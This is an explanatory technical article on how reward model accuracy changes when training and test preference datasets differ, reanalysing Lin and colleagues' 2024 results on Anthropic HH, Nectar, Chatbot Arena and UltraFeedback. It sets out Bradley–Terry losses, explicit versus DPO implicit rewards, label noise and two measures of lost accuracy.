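# How reward model accuracy changes when preference data shifts from Anthropic HH to Nectar or Chatbot Arena

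## Reward models, the preference datasets, and two ways to measure lost accuracy

A reward model is a language model that scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on records of people's choices between responses, so that it gives the preferred response the higher score. They use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that turns a general text predictor into a usable assistant. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the assistant towards answers with high scores.

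The choices come from a preference dataset, which is a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and a label for the better one. Public ones include Anthropic HH (conversations between paid workers and Anthropic's early models), Chatbot Arena Conversations (votes by visitors to a website) and Nectar (rankings made by GPT-4). In use, a reward model mostly has to score new prompts and answers by newer models, so its accuracy on held-out pairs from its own dataset can overstate how well it will do. Researchers therefore train on one dataset and test on another. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) did this with six datasets in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, and described the moves from HH to Nectar and from HH to Arena as "heavy distribution shifts". The large loss of accuracy they reported there was mainly in implicit reward models, which are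 a by-product of a training method called DPO, while explicit reward models, the ordinary kind, lost little.

### What a reward model is for

Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, calls preference data the proxy signal used in its place. This works because people and AI judges find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) explains that the data consists of choices rather than scores because human raters struggle to give an answer an accurate absolute score but can usually say which of two they prefer.

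So the label is only relative. Both answers to a prompt may be wrong, as Lambert points out, but the reward model can still learn from a label favoring the less wrong one. Its scores are relative too, so a score of 3 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

The standard recipe has two stages. Developers first fit the reward model $r$ to the dataset. Then the language model in training, called the policy and written $\pi$, answers a set of prompts, and an algorithm (most often PPO, proximal policy optimization) adjusts it to raise

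$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the policy's response, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

The policy still moves far from the starting model. Dong and colleagues cite Anthropic's runs, where the average ratio between the trained policy's probability for a response and the starting model's exceeded $e^{25}$. By then the reward model is scoring text unlike anything its annotators compared. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several samples or to label new pairs for another round of training, often on prompts from other sources.

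### From pairs to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. It takes the probability that a judge prefers response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ to depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

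$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

over the $N$ labelled pairs. A pair costs almost nothing when the preferred response is far ahead. When it is far behind, the cost grows roughly in proportion to the gap.

An explicit reward model gets its score from a new output layer. Its makers take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a linear layer with a single output:

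$$r_{\text{exp}}(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y),$$

where $h(x,y)$ is the network's internal vector after it has processed the prompt and response, and $w$ is a vector of weights. The loss above trains $w$ together with the network underneath.

An implicit reward model has no such layer. It comes out of direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. The justification starts from the objective with the KL penalty, whose best possible policy has a known form:

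$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one response's score is subtracted from another's. DPO puts the remaining term into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on that. Afterwards anyone can read a score off the finished model:

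$$r_{\text{imp}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

DPO's implicit reward for a response is $\beta$ times the increase in the response's log-probability over the reference model. Dong and colleagues note that, with perfect optimisation, DPO would arrive at the same policy as the two-stage recipe. But two real networks trained on finite data may still rank unfamiliar responses differently.

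As an invented example of both formulas, suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. Response A gives times for soft and hard yolks in two sentences, response B is "Ten minutes.", and the annotator picks A. If an explicit model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the predicted probability that a judge picks A is 69%, and the pair adds 0.37 to the loss.

For the implicit model, let $\beta = 0.03$, the value Lin and colleagues used. Suppose A's log-probability is −60 under the reference model and −45 under the DPO model. This rise of 15 gives A a score of 0.45. B's log-probability falls from −6 to −11, so its score is −0.15. The gap is 0.60, and the predicted probability that A is preferred is 65%. The DPO model would still be far more likely to write B than A, because short texts nearly always have higher probability than long ones, but the implicit score depends only on the change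 in log-probability.

Pairwise accuracy, the measure used in almost all of this literature, is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing gives 50%. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't matter, so a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 5.

### What the datasets contain

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH. Lin and colleagues give the most useful descriptions of Arena and Nectar. *AIR* (2025), a study of how the parts of a preference dataset affect training, gives the most useful descriptions of UltraFeedback, a large collection of GPT-4 ratings. HelpSteer3-Preference comes from NVIDIA. Lambert lists the HelpSteer series among the largest recent releases of human preference data as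 of 2026.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | What wrote the responses | Who labelled them | Typical material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Crowdworkers, in live chat | Anthropic's early models, nearly all with 52 billion parameters | The same crowdworkers | Dialogue over several turns: requests for help, and attempts to provoke harm |
| Chatbot Arena Conversations | Visitors to the Arena website, April to June 2023 | Two chat models side by side | The same visitors | Whatever visitors chose to type, over one turn or several |
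| Nectar | Existing prompt collections, HH among them | GPT-4, two GPT-3.5 models, Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-4, ranking seven responses | Chat prompts and instructions |
| UltraFeedback | Six existing prompt collections | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, LLaMA variants, Falcon, MPT | GPT-4, rating four qualities | Instructions, questions, some with false premises |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | A mix of tasks and languages | Language models | People | Varied tasks, in more than one language |

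The tests also use two other datasets. WebGPT contains about 13,000 human comparisons of answers to questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. The answers were written with the help of web browsing. The summarisation data contains human choices between short summaries, mostly of Reddit posts.

HH consists of two datasets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In both, crowdworkers typed a message, chose between two responses, and continued the conversation from there, making about four comparisons per conversation. For the helpfulness data, Anthropic asked workers to choose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, workers tried to make the model misbehave and were asked to choose the more *harmful* response, so those labels have to be reversed for training. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

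The responses also changed as collection went on. The first tranche (44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons) used a model that Anthropic had fine-tuned to behave as if its prompt always included a set of exemplary dialogues. The second (52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness) used a reward model to pick the best of several samples, usually 16. The last had 22,000 helpfulness comparisons on models trained with RLHF, and no harmlessness data. Almost all of HH's harmlessness data therefore comes from the weakest of these response models.

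Arena's labels are odd in a different way, because the visitor votes on a whole conversation and the two models' conversations can diverge after the first turn. For this reason, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, removed every conversation of more than one turn. They also removed ties, which Arena allows. A Bradley–Terry model needs two responses to the same prompt, and a vote on two diverging conversations does not quite provide that.

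Ivison and colleagues count about 20,900 UltraFeedback prompts from Flan (a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions), 19,900 from ShareGPT (ChatGPT conversations that users posted), 10,000 from Evol-Instruct and 9,900 from UltraChat. FalseQA and TruthfulQA, two small sets of trick questions, supply the other 3,150.

Nectar draws on many of the same sources. Lin and colleagues list lmsys-chat-1M, ShareGPT, Anthropic HH, UltraFeedback, Evol-Instruct and Flan among its prompt sources. In *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, the information page for a model that Nectar's makers trained on the dataset, Zhu, Frick and colleagues thank the LMSYS organisation for lmsys-chat-1M and name Anthropic, ShareGPT and Flan among the providers of datasets and base models. Neither work gives the share of each source, which matters for any test from HH to Nectar because some of Nectar's prompts come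 from HH. The overlap also matters for tests between Arena and Nectar, since lmsys-chat-1M is a large set of real chats from LMSYS, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena.

The sizes need care as well, because different papers cut the same dataset into pairs in different ways.

| Dataset | As collected | Pairs in Lin and colleagues | Pairs in Ivison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | about 162,000 comparisons | 115,000 | 158,530 |
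| Chatbot Arena Conversations | 33,000 conversations | 22,000 | 20,465 |
| Nectar | 183,000 prompts, 7 responses each | 365,000 | 180,099 |
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts, 4 responses each | 340,000 | 60,908 |

Seven ranked responses make 21 possible pairs per prompt, which gives the 3.8 million comparisons that The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback* reports for Nectar. Lin and colleagues' total works out to about two pairs per prompt, and Ivison and colleagues' to about one. The top-ranked response should be easier to tell from the bottom one than the third is from the fourth, so two papers that report "accuracy on Nectar" may have used tests of quite different difficulty, depending on which pairs they chose. Papers can also use different parts of HH. Lin and colleagues do not say which parts they kept, though their 115,000 pairs come close to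 the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons alone. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) uses both the helpfulness and harmlessness halves and keeps only the last round of each dialogue.

### Three things that can change

A preference dataset comes about in three steps. Somebody supplies a prompt, one or two models answer it, and a judge picks. Dong and colleagues write the process in just this form:

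$$x \sim d, \qquad y_1 \sim \pi_1(\cdot \mid x),\; y_2 \sim \pi_2(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \text{label} \sim P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

Each step can differ between training and testing. *Prompt shift* is a change in $d$, the source of the prompts. *Response shift* is a change in $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the source or style of the responses, while the prompts stay the same. Lin and colleagues define these two shifts similarly. *Labelling shift* is a change in $P$, which happens when a different judge labels the data or the same judge applies a different standard.

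Labelling shift can push a reward model's accuracy below chance, which the other two kinds of shift seldom do. Bai and colleagues trained explicit reward models mainly on one half of HH and tested them on the other half, where they did much worse than chance. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score 50%, so these models had learned a preference that was reversed in the test data. For example, polite refusals are preferred in the harmlessness data but rejected in the helpfulness data. The prompts also differ between the halves, so this is not a pure case of labelling shift, but a change of prompts alone would be unlikely to reverse the ranking. Models trained on a mixture of both halves handled both.

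Switching from one dataset to another changes the prompts, responses and labels together. From HH to Arena, volunteers replace paid workers as both prompt writers and judges, and the responses come from other, mostly newer models. From HH to Nectar, the responses change, GPT-4 replaces the crowdworkers as judge, and only some of the prompts change. A drop in accuracy on either dataset could therefore come from any of the three shifts. Lin and colleagues call these shifts heavy but mention only prompts and responses, not labels. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, are more careful, treating each dataset as a domain with its own prompts, response styles, annotation protocol and artefacts, and testing transfer with all of these changing together.

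### Source drop and target shortfall

"How much accuracy is lost?" has two reasonable answers, and papers often give one without mentioning the other. Write $A(S \to T)$ for the accuracy of a model trained on dataset $S$ and tested on dataset $T$. Then

$$\text{source drop} = A(S \to S) - A(S \to T),$$
$$\text{target shortfall} = A(T \to T) - A(S \to T).$$

The source drop compares one model's accuracy on two test sets, while the target shortfall compares two models' accuracy on one test set. Suppose a model trained on $S$ gets 70% on $S$ and 68% on $T$, and a model trained on $T$ gets 78% on $T$. The source drop is 2 percentage points and the target shortfall is 10. The source drop alone suggests that the model transfers almost perfectly, whereas the target shortfall suggests that it misses a good part of what there was to learn.

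The source drop is easy to compute because it needs only one model, but it depends on both how well the model transfers and how hard the test is. If $T$ has clearer differences between its responses, or cleaner labels, a model can transfer badly and still show no drop, or even a negative one. If $T$ is harder, the model scores worse even if it transfers well.

The target shortfall avoids this problem by holding the test fixed, but it depends on a comparison model trained on $T$. That model has had the chance to learn whatever is peculiar to $T$, including the habits of its judge and any accident in how its makers paired the responses. Some of the shortfall therefore arises because the model being tested hasn't learned these quirks, which might not matter to a developer who wants good judgement. A small training set also produces a weak comparison model, which makes the shortfall misleadingly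 small. Arena, with some 20,000 usable pairs, is the obvious example.

Measuring the target shortfall requires a model trained on the target dataset. In their comparison across the six datasets, Lin and colleagues trained models only on HH, Arena and UltraFeedback, so they report both measures for the shift from HH to Arena but only the source drop for HH to Nectar. Both measures have to compare explicit models with explicit models and implicit with implicit, because the two types can start from different accuracies on the source.

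### What noisy labels do to the numbers

Preference labels are often wrong, or at least not what another judge would have chosen. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 0.5 higher than another should win only 62% of the time, so in a large set of such pairs, about 38% of the labels will favour the lower-scoring response even if no judge makes a mistake.

The simplest way to see the effect on accuracy is to suppose that a share $e$ of the test labels has been flipped at random. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy. The model agrees with the recorded label when it is right and the label is intact, or when it is wrong and the label is flipped:

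$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a.$$

With $e = 0.25$, a true accuracy of 90% is measured as 70%, and 80% is measured as 65%, so a real loss of ten points appears as a loss of five. Even a perfect model would score only 75%.

Label noise affects the two measures differently. Both accuracies in a target shortfall come from the same labels, so noise only multiplies the shortfall by $1-2e$. In a source drop, the two test sets may have different amounts of noise, which can create a drop even when true accuracy is the same on both. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 85% on both datasets. If 10% of the source labels and 25% of the target labels are flipped, its measured accuracy is 78% on the source and 67.5% on the target, a source drop of 10.5 points caused entirely by noise.

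Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labeled HH on only about 63% of comparisons, which they call poor compared with similar projects. If researchers and workers each err independently at the same rate $e$, 63% agreement implies $e \approx 0.25$, the value in the example. On that assumption, a reward model with 70% measured accuracy on HH would be right nearly 90% of the time.

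That may be too generous. The figure rests on about 320 comparisons, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. The disagreement also can't all be random. If the researchers had always been right and the workers' errors had been pure chance, $e$ would be 0.37 and no model could measure above 63% on such labels. But Lin and colleagues' explicit and implicit models reach 70% or more on HH's test set. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from consistent differences in taste, which a reward model can learn. For example, Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

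*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH, also reports an agreement figure, but for sorting items into harmful, unhelpful and acceptable. A second round of annotation covered 400 items, and the two rounds reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many individual items changed category between rounds, although the category totals hardly changed. This kappa does not directly measure agreement on which of two responses people prefer.

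Lin and colleagues give no agreement figure for Arena, and one can't be calculated from the dataset because each conversation has only one vote, from the visitor who held it. Any estimate of $e$ for Arena has to come from outside the dataset, and without one it is hard to say how much of a source drop from HH to Arena is noise.

Nectar and UltraFeedback have the opposite problem, because a single model, GPT-4, judged both and its errors tend to repeat. For example, it favoured responses listed first or second, and The Decoder reports that Nectar's makers had to devise a way around this. The random-flip formula does not cover such errors. A reward model trained on GPT-4's labels can learn GPT-4's mistakes and have them marked correct on another dataset with the same judge, while a model trained on HH could not have learned them.

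## Training on Anthropic HH and testing on Nectar and Arena

The idea that shifting from HH to Nectar or Arena especially hurts a reward model's accuracy comes from a short passage in an appendix to a paper by Lin and colleagues. They tested models across datasets mainly to find out whether the implicit reward of a DPO model is as good as an explicit reward model.

Earlier evidence had looked good for DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, took a DPO policy and a PPO policy trained to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, against 26% for the PPO policy's. But this tested only the policies' writing, and a policy could write well on new material while its implicit reward ranks other models' responses badly.

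### Three training sets and six test sets

Lin and colleagues started from Google's Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B and a version of Mistral-7B, all of which could already follow instructions. These models have roughly 2 or 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024 but common for reward models. They trained each model separately on HH, Arena and UltraFeedback, once as an explicit reward model and once with DPO. They then measured pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on the five other datasets. They used Nectar, WebGPT and the summarisation data only for testing.

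The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three random seeds. "Other five" is the average over the datasets that the model did not train on.

| Starting model | Trained on | Own test set, explicit | Own test set, implicit | Other five, explicit | Other five, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
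| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

On the datasets they were trained on, explicit and implicit models each lead in four of the nine rows, with one tie. On the other five datasets, the explicit model leads in all nine rows, by 2.8 points on average. Lin and colleagues report that, across individual runs, explicit models win 52.4% of comparisons on the training dataset and 95.2% on other datasets. Those percentages match 11 and 20 wins out of 21, but three models, three training sets and three seeds should make 27 runs, so the count seems to leave some out.

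Averaged over the nine rows, accuracy on the other five datasets is 10.4 points below accuracy on the training dataset for explicit models and 13.2 points below for implicit ones. Most of the drop for implicit models therefore also occurs in explicit models. The paper's abstract gives the implicit models' "mean drop in accuracy" as 3%, which matches the 2.8-point gap between the two kinds of model, not the much larger drop from changing datasets.

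The abstract also gives a maximum drop of 7%. The largest gap between the two kinds of model in the paper's tabulated accuracies for the six preference datasets is 4.97 points, so the 7% figure may come from the paper's tests of prompt shift and response shift alone, whose results appear only in a chart.

The gap depends on the starting model. It averages 3.7 points for Gemma-2B and 3.2 for Mistral-7B but only 1.4 for Gemma-7B, where the standard deviation between seeds is sometimes larger than the gap. It also depends on the training set, with HH giving the widest gap for all three starting models. The follow-up paper, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), used six newer models and found that implicit models do worse when the wording of responses changes, but as well or better when the subject changes to mathematics or code.

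### From HH to Nectar and Arena

Only Gemma-2B, the smallest of the three models, has a separate accuracy for each test set. Italics mark tests on the dataset the model was trained on.

| Trained on | Kind | HH | Arena | Nectar | UltraFeedback | WebGPT | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | explicit | *70.42* | 67.35 | 68.93 | 63.92 | 59.50 | 55.22 |
| HH | implicit | *70.75* | 62.63 | 63.96 | 60.11 | 59.57 | 56.52 |
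| Arena | explicit | 54.17 | *74.13* | 67.78 | 66.24 | 59.08 | 58.73 |
| Arena | implicit | 52.39 | *72.87* | 68.75 | 67.02 | 58.64 | 55.19 |
| UltraFeedback | explicit | 57.98 | 74.38 | 69.70 | *77.73* | 62.17 | 62.47 |
| UltraFeedback | implicit | 56.78 | 71.14 | 65.43 | *74.20* | 57.31 | 60.64 |

The explicit model trained on HH goes from 70.42% on HH to 68.93% on Nectar. The implicit one starts slightly higher, at 70.75%, and falls to 63.96%. On Arena they reach 67.35% and 62.63%. In terms of the two measures of lost accuracy, in percentage points:

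| From → to | Source drop, explicit | Source drop, implicit | Target shortfall, explicit | Target shortfall, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH → Nectar | 1.49 | 6.79 | no Nectar-trained model | no Nectar-trained model |
| HH → Arena | 3.07 | 8.12 | 6.78 | 10.24 |
| Arena → Nectar | 6.35 | 4.12 | no Nectar-trained model | no Nectar-trained model |
| Arena → HH | 19.96 | 20.48 | 16.25 | 18.36 |
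| UltraFeedback → Arena | 3.35 | 3.06 | −0.25 | 1.73 |
| UltraFeedback → HH | 19.75 | 17.42 | 12.44 | 13.97 |

Per 1,000 pairs, the explicit model makes about 15 more errors on Nectar than on HH, and the implicit model makes about 68 more. On Arena, the increases are about 31 and 81, respectively.

The explicit model's losses look small partly because HH is a hard test. Its labels are noisy, and even models trained on HH get only about 70% on it, which leaves less room for accuracy to fall than a starting point of 78% would. The target shortfall avoids this problem by comparing the model with one trained on the target data. On Arena, the explicit model trained on HH scores 6.78 points below a model trained on Arena votes, more than double its 3.07-point loss, even though Arena supplied only a fifth as many training pairs.

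The table has no such comparison for Nectar. The best Nectar score is 69.70%, from the explicit model trained on UltraFeedback, which shares a judge and several prompt sources with Nectar. The HH model scores within 0.8 points of that. These results don't show whether the HH model transfers to Nectar very well, or whether Nectar's pairs are hard to rank and a model trained on Nectar itself would score much higher.

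### What "heavy" meant

In the appendix, Lin and colleagues concede that implicit models don't always do worse. After training on Arena, the implicit Gemma-2B is about a point ahead of the explicit one on both UltraFeedback and Nectar. They describe Arena and Nectar as "two chat datasets", and contrast this shift with "heavy distribution shifts" such as HH to Nectar and HH to Arena, where both prompts and responses differ from the training data and the implicit model's performance drops substantially.

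The remark is therefore about the gap between two kinds of model. On the shifts described as heavy, the explicit model leads by 4.97 points on Nectar and 4.72 points on Arena. The remark is not a claim that reward models in general lose much accuracy from HH to Nectar, and the accompanying results show that explicit models don't.

The paper also doesn't measure how heavy a shift is, and its list of experiments puts every cross-dataset test in one category, "mixture". Prompts and responses change in all fifteen of these tests, including Arena to Nectar. A big change in both is not enough to hurt implicit models more, since the implicit model is 1.30 points ahead on the move from HH's conversations to summaries of Reddit posts. One of the widest gaps in the table, 4.86 points, is on the move from UltraFeedback to WebGPT, which the passage doesn't mention.

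The explicit model wins 11 of the fifteen moves for Gemma-2B, or 73%. The figure of over 90% comes from averaging five test sets before comparing, which hides the exceptions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states more generally that the implicit reward "struggles to generalize effectively, especially under distribution shifts". That description fits the averages but is a poor guide to any particular pair of datasets.

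### Do chat datasets transfer better to each other?

Because Arena and Nectar are both chat data, a model might transfer between them more easily than from HH to either. The results for implicit models on Nectar are consistent with this. The Arena-trained model scores 68.75%, nearly five points above the HH-trained model's 63.96%, despite having a smaller training set.

For explicit models the order reverses, with the HH-trained model scoring 68.93% on Nectar and the Arena-trained model 67.78%. The 1.15-point difference is too small to show that HH is the better source, but it doesn't support the idea that Arena is. The Arena model's accuracy drops 6.35 points from its own test data to Nectar, compared with 1.49 for the HH model, mainly because the Arena model starts from a higher score.

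Whether "similar chat datasets transfer better" holds here depends on the kind of reward model, though a real similarity between Arena and Nectar ought to help both kinds. HH also consists of chat, and some of Nectar's prompts come from it, so the label "chat dataset" doesn't separate HH from the other two.

The UltraFeedback results also count against the idea. UltraFeedback's prompts and its judge, GPT-4, are unlike Arena's, yet the explicit model trained on it gets 74.38% on Arena, against 74.13% for the explicit model trained on Arena. Its target shortfall is therefore −0.25 points, which is effectively zero. The implicit model has a small shortfall of 1.73 points.

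One likely reason is that Arena's small training set produces a weak comparison model. A model trained on 340,000 Arena votes would presumably score above 74% on Arena, and the shortfall would reappear. But with the data that exist, training on 22,000 votes from the target population gave no higher accuracy than training on a large AI-labelled dataset from elsewhere. The explicit UltraFeedback model is the most accurate of the models trained on other datasets on all five of its shifted test sets.

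### The largest loss is in the other direction

The worst transfer between any two datasets in the table is from Arena to HH. The explicit model's accuracy falls from 74.13% to 54.17% and the implicit model's from 72.87% to 52.39%, so both lose about twenty points and end a little above chance. From HH to Arena, the explicit model loses 3.07 points and the implicit model loses 8.12. This difference is hard to explain if heavy shift is a distance between two datasets, since a distance should be the same in both directions.

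Part of the asymmetry arises because HH is a difficult test. The target shortfall excludes that effect and is still 16.25 points for explicit models, against 6.78 in the other direction. Noise in HH's labels can't explain the shortfall, because models trained on HH are tested on the same labels and get 70% of them right. Noise would make the measured shortfall smaller than the true one. If a quarter of HH's labels were flipped at random, the rough figure that Anthropic's agreement check suggests, a measured 70.42% would mean a true accuracy of about 91%, and 54.17% would mean about 58%, for a shortfall of 32.5 points. This assumes purely random errors, which is doubtful for HH.

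Arena's small size is not enough to explain this. UltraFeedback is fifteen times larger, and the explicit model trained on it gets only 57.98% on HH. That is better than the Arena model's 54.17%, but 12.44 points below a model trained on HH. Both explicit models reach at least 66% on Nectar, so they have learned something that carries over to other chat data, but it helps little in predicting the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers.

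It matters which half of HH the study used, because a model that had learned to prefer helpful answers would get many harmlessness pairs backwards, which could explain accuracies in the low fifties. The pair counts suggest that the study used the helpfulness half. Dong and colleagues, who share the senior researcher Tong Zhang with this study, list cleaned versions of HH with 115,396 pairs and UltraFeedback with 340,025, and both match the rounded sizes here. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists a set of exactly 115,396 pairs as "HH-RLHF-Helpful". If so, people chose the more *helpful* answer in the test pairs, and a clash between helpfulness and harmlessness cannot explain the near-chance scores.

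The scores appear to be above chance. *CLHA* (2024), a paper on another training method, gives the sizes of HH's test files, and the three helpfulness files total 6,240 pairs. If the study tested on all of them, the standard error near 50% is about 0.6 points, so even the implicit Arena model's 52.39% is nearly four standard errors above chance.

### How the averages mislead

Based on the table of averages, HH seems to be a better training set than Arena for accuracy on other datasets. On Gemma-2B, the explicit reward model trained on HH averages 64.1% on the other five datasets, compared with 62.2% for the one trained on Arena. The gap is wider for the other two starting models, at 3.0 and 3.5 points.

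But the "other five" are different for each training set. The HH model's five include Arena, where it does well. The Arena model's five include HH, where every outside model does badly. Four of the test sets are common to both, and on those the explicit Gemma-2B models score as follows:

$$\text{HH-trained: } \frac{63.92 + 59.50 + 55.22 + 68.93}{4} = 61.9, \qquad \text{Arena-trained: } \frac{66.24 + 59.08 + 58.73 + 67.78}{4} = 63.0.$$

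On these four test sets, the order reverses and the Arena-trained model leads. The lead is larger for implicit models, at 62.4 to 60.0. HH-trained models had appeared better because their averages excluded the HH test set. Lin and colleagues do not break down the averages for Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, so it is unknown whether the order also reverses for them.

The same problem affects any claim that models trained on one dataset "generalise better" when each model's own training set is left out of its tests, so the models are compared on different datasets. UltraFeedback still leads on the three datasets that none of the models were trained on (Nectar, WebGPT and summarisation), where the explicit UltraFeedback model averages 64.8%, the Arena model 61.9% and the HH model 61.2%.

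### Training size, shared prompts and missing error bars

Size is the most obvious confound. The training sets range from 22,000 to 340,000 pairs, and no experiment in the study equalizes their sizes, so the table doesn't show how much of UltraFeedback's strength comes from its content and how much from its size. The sizes are also not quite certain, because a note on computing time in the same paper puts the UltraFeedback training data at about 100,000 samples.

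Nectar's prompts also overlap with those of HH and UltraFeedback, and Lin and colleagues describe no step to remove prompts used in training. An HH-trained model may therefore have been trained on some of Nectar's prompts, though not on the responses. This would make the shift from HH to Nectar smaller than the word "heavy" suggests, and it might be why the explicit model loses so little accuracy. It would not explain why the implicit model, which was trained on the same prompts, loses 6.79 points.

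The training recipes also differ, with one pass over the data for explicit models and two passes at a lower learning rate for DPO. The researchers chose these settings by accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and used them for HH and Arena without further tuning. In their trials on Gemma-7B, accuracy ranged from 80.0% to 81.4% across settings for the explicit model and from 78.1% to 80.5% for the implicit model. Those ranges are about as wide as the gap between the two kinds of model on shifted data.

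The accuracies for individual test sets have no error bars and don't fully agree with the table of averages. For the Arena-trained Gemma-2B, the five shifted accuracies average 61.2% for the explicit model and 60.4% for the implicit one, but the table of averages lists 62.2% and 59.2%. The explicit model's lead is therefore 0.8 points using the individual accuracies and 3.0 using the table of averages. The corresponding leads are 2.4 and 4.4 points for HH, and 3.1 and 3.6 for UltraFeedback.

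The two tables probably come from different runs or different test samples. If the detailed table showed just one of the three seeds, its results for the Arena-trained models could be at most 1.4 standard deviations from the three-seed means, but they are four and five away. Giving some test sets more weight in the average wouldn't explain the mismatch either. The explicit Arena model leads by 3 points or more only on summarisation, where it scores 58.73%, and no weighting that favours summarisation enough to produce a 3-point lead can also produce an average of 62.2%.

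Differences of a point or two in the detailed table are weak evidence. The explicit model's 1.49-point drop from HH to Nectar could easily be zero or three, and UltraFeedback's quarter-point lead on Arena is effectively a tie. If Arena's test set held a tenth of its 22,000 pairs, sampling alone would give each accuracy a standard error of about 0.9 points. The implicit model's drops in accuracy from HH to Nectar and Arena are too large to be noise of this size, and so is the collapse on HH.

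### The same models on RewardBench

Lin and colleagues also tested the Gemma-2B models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models with pairs on easy chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. None of the models were trained on RewardBench, so models from all three training sets can be compared on the same test, unlike with the averages over the "other five" datasets.

| Trained on | Kind | Chat, easy | Chat, hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
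|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | explicit | 89.61 | 35.86 | 37.70 | 62.02 | 56.30 |
| Arena | implicit | 95.83 | 37.50 | 33.33 | 73.64 | 60.08 |
| HH | explicit | 89.33 | 40.35 | 74.05 | 70.34 | 68.52 |
| HH | implicit | 65.63 | 47.66 | 68.23 | 64.95 | 61.62 |
| UltraFeedback | explicit | 95.79 | 46.60 | 52.43 | 82.95 | 69.44 |
| UltraFeedback | implicit | 93.75 | 39.06 | 50.52 | 71.74 | 63.77 |

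The explicit model scores 6.9 points higher than the implicit model on average after training on HH and 5.7 points higher after UltraFeedback, but 3.8 points lower after Arena. The researchers found the Arena result surprising and suggested that it may be because two of the benchmark's four parts are chat. However, reasoning contributes more to the implicit model's lead. After training on Arena, the implicit model is ahead by 11.6 points on reasoning and by 6.2 and 1.6 on the two chat parts, and it trails on safety.

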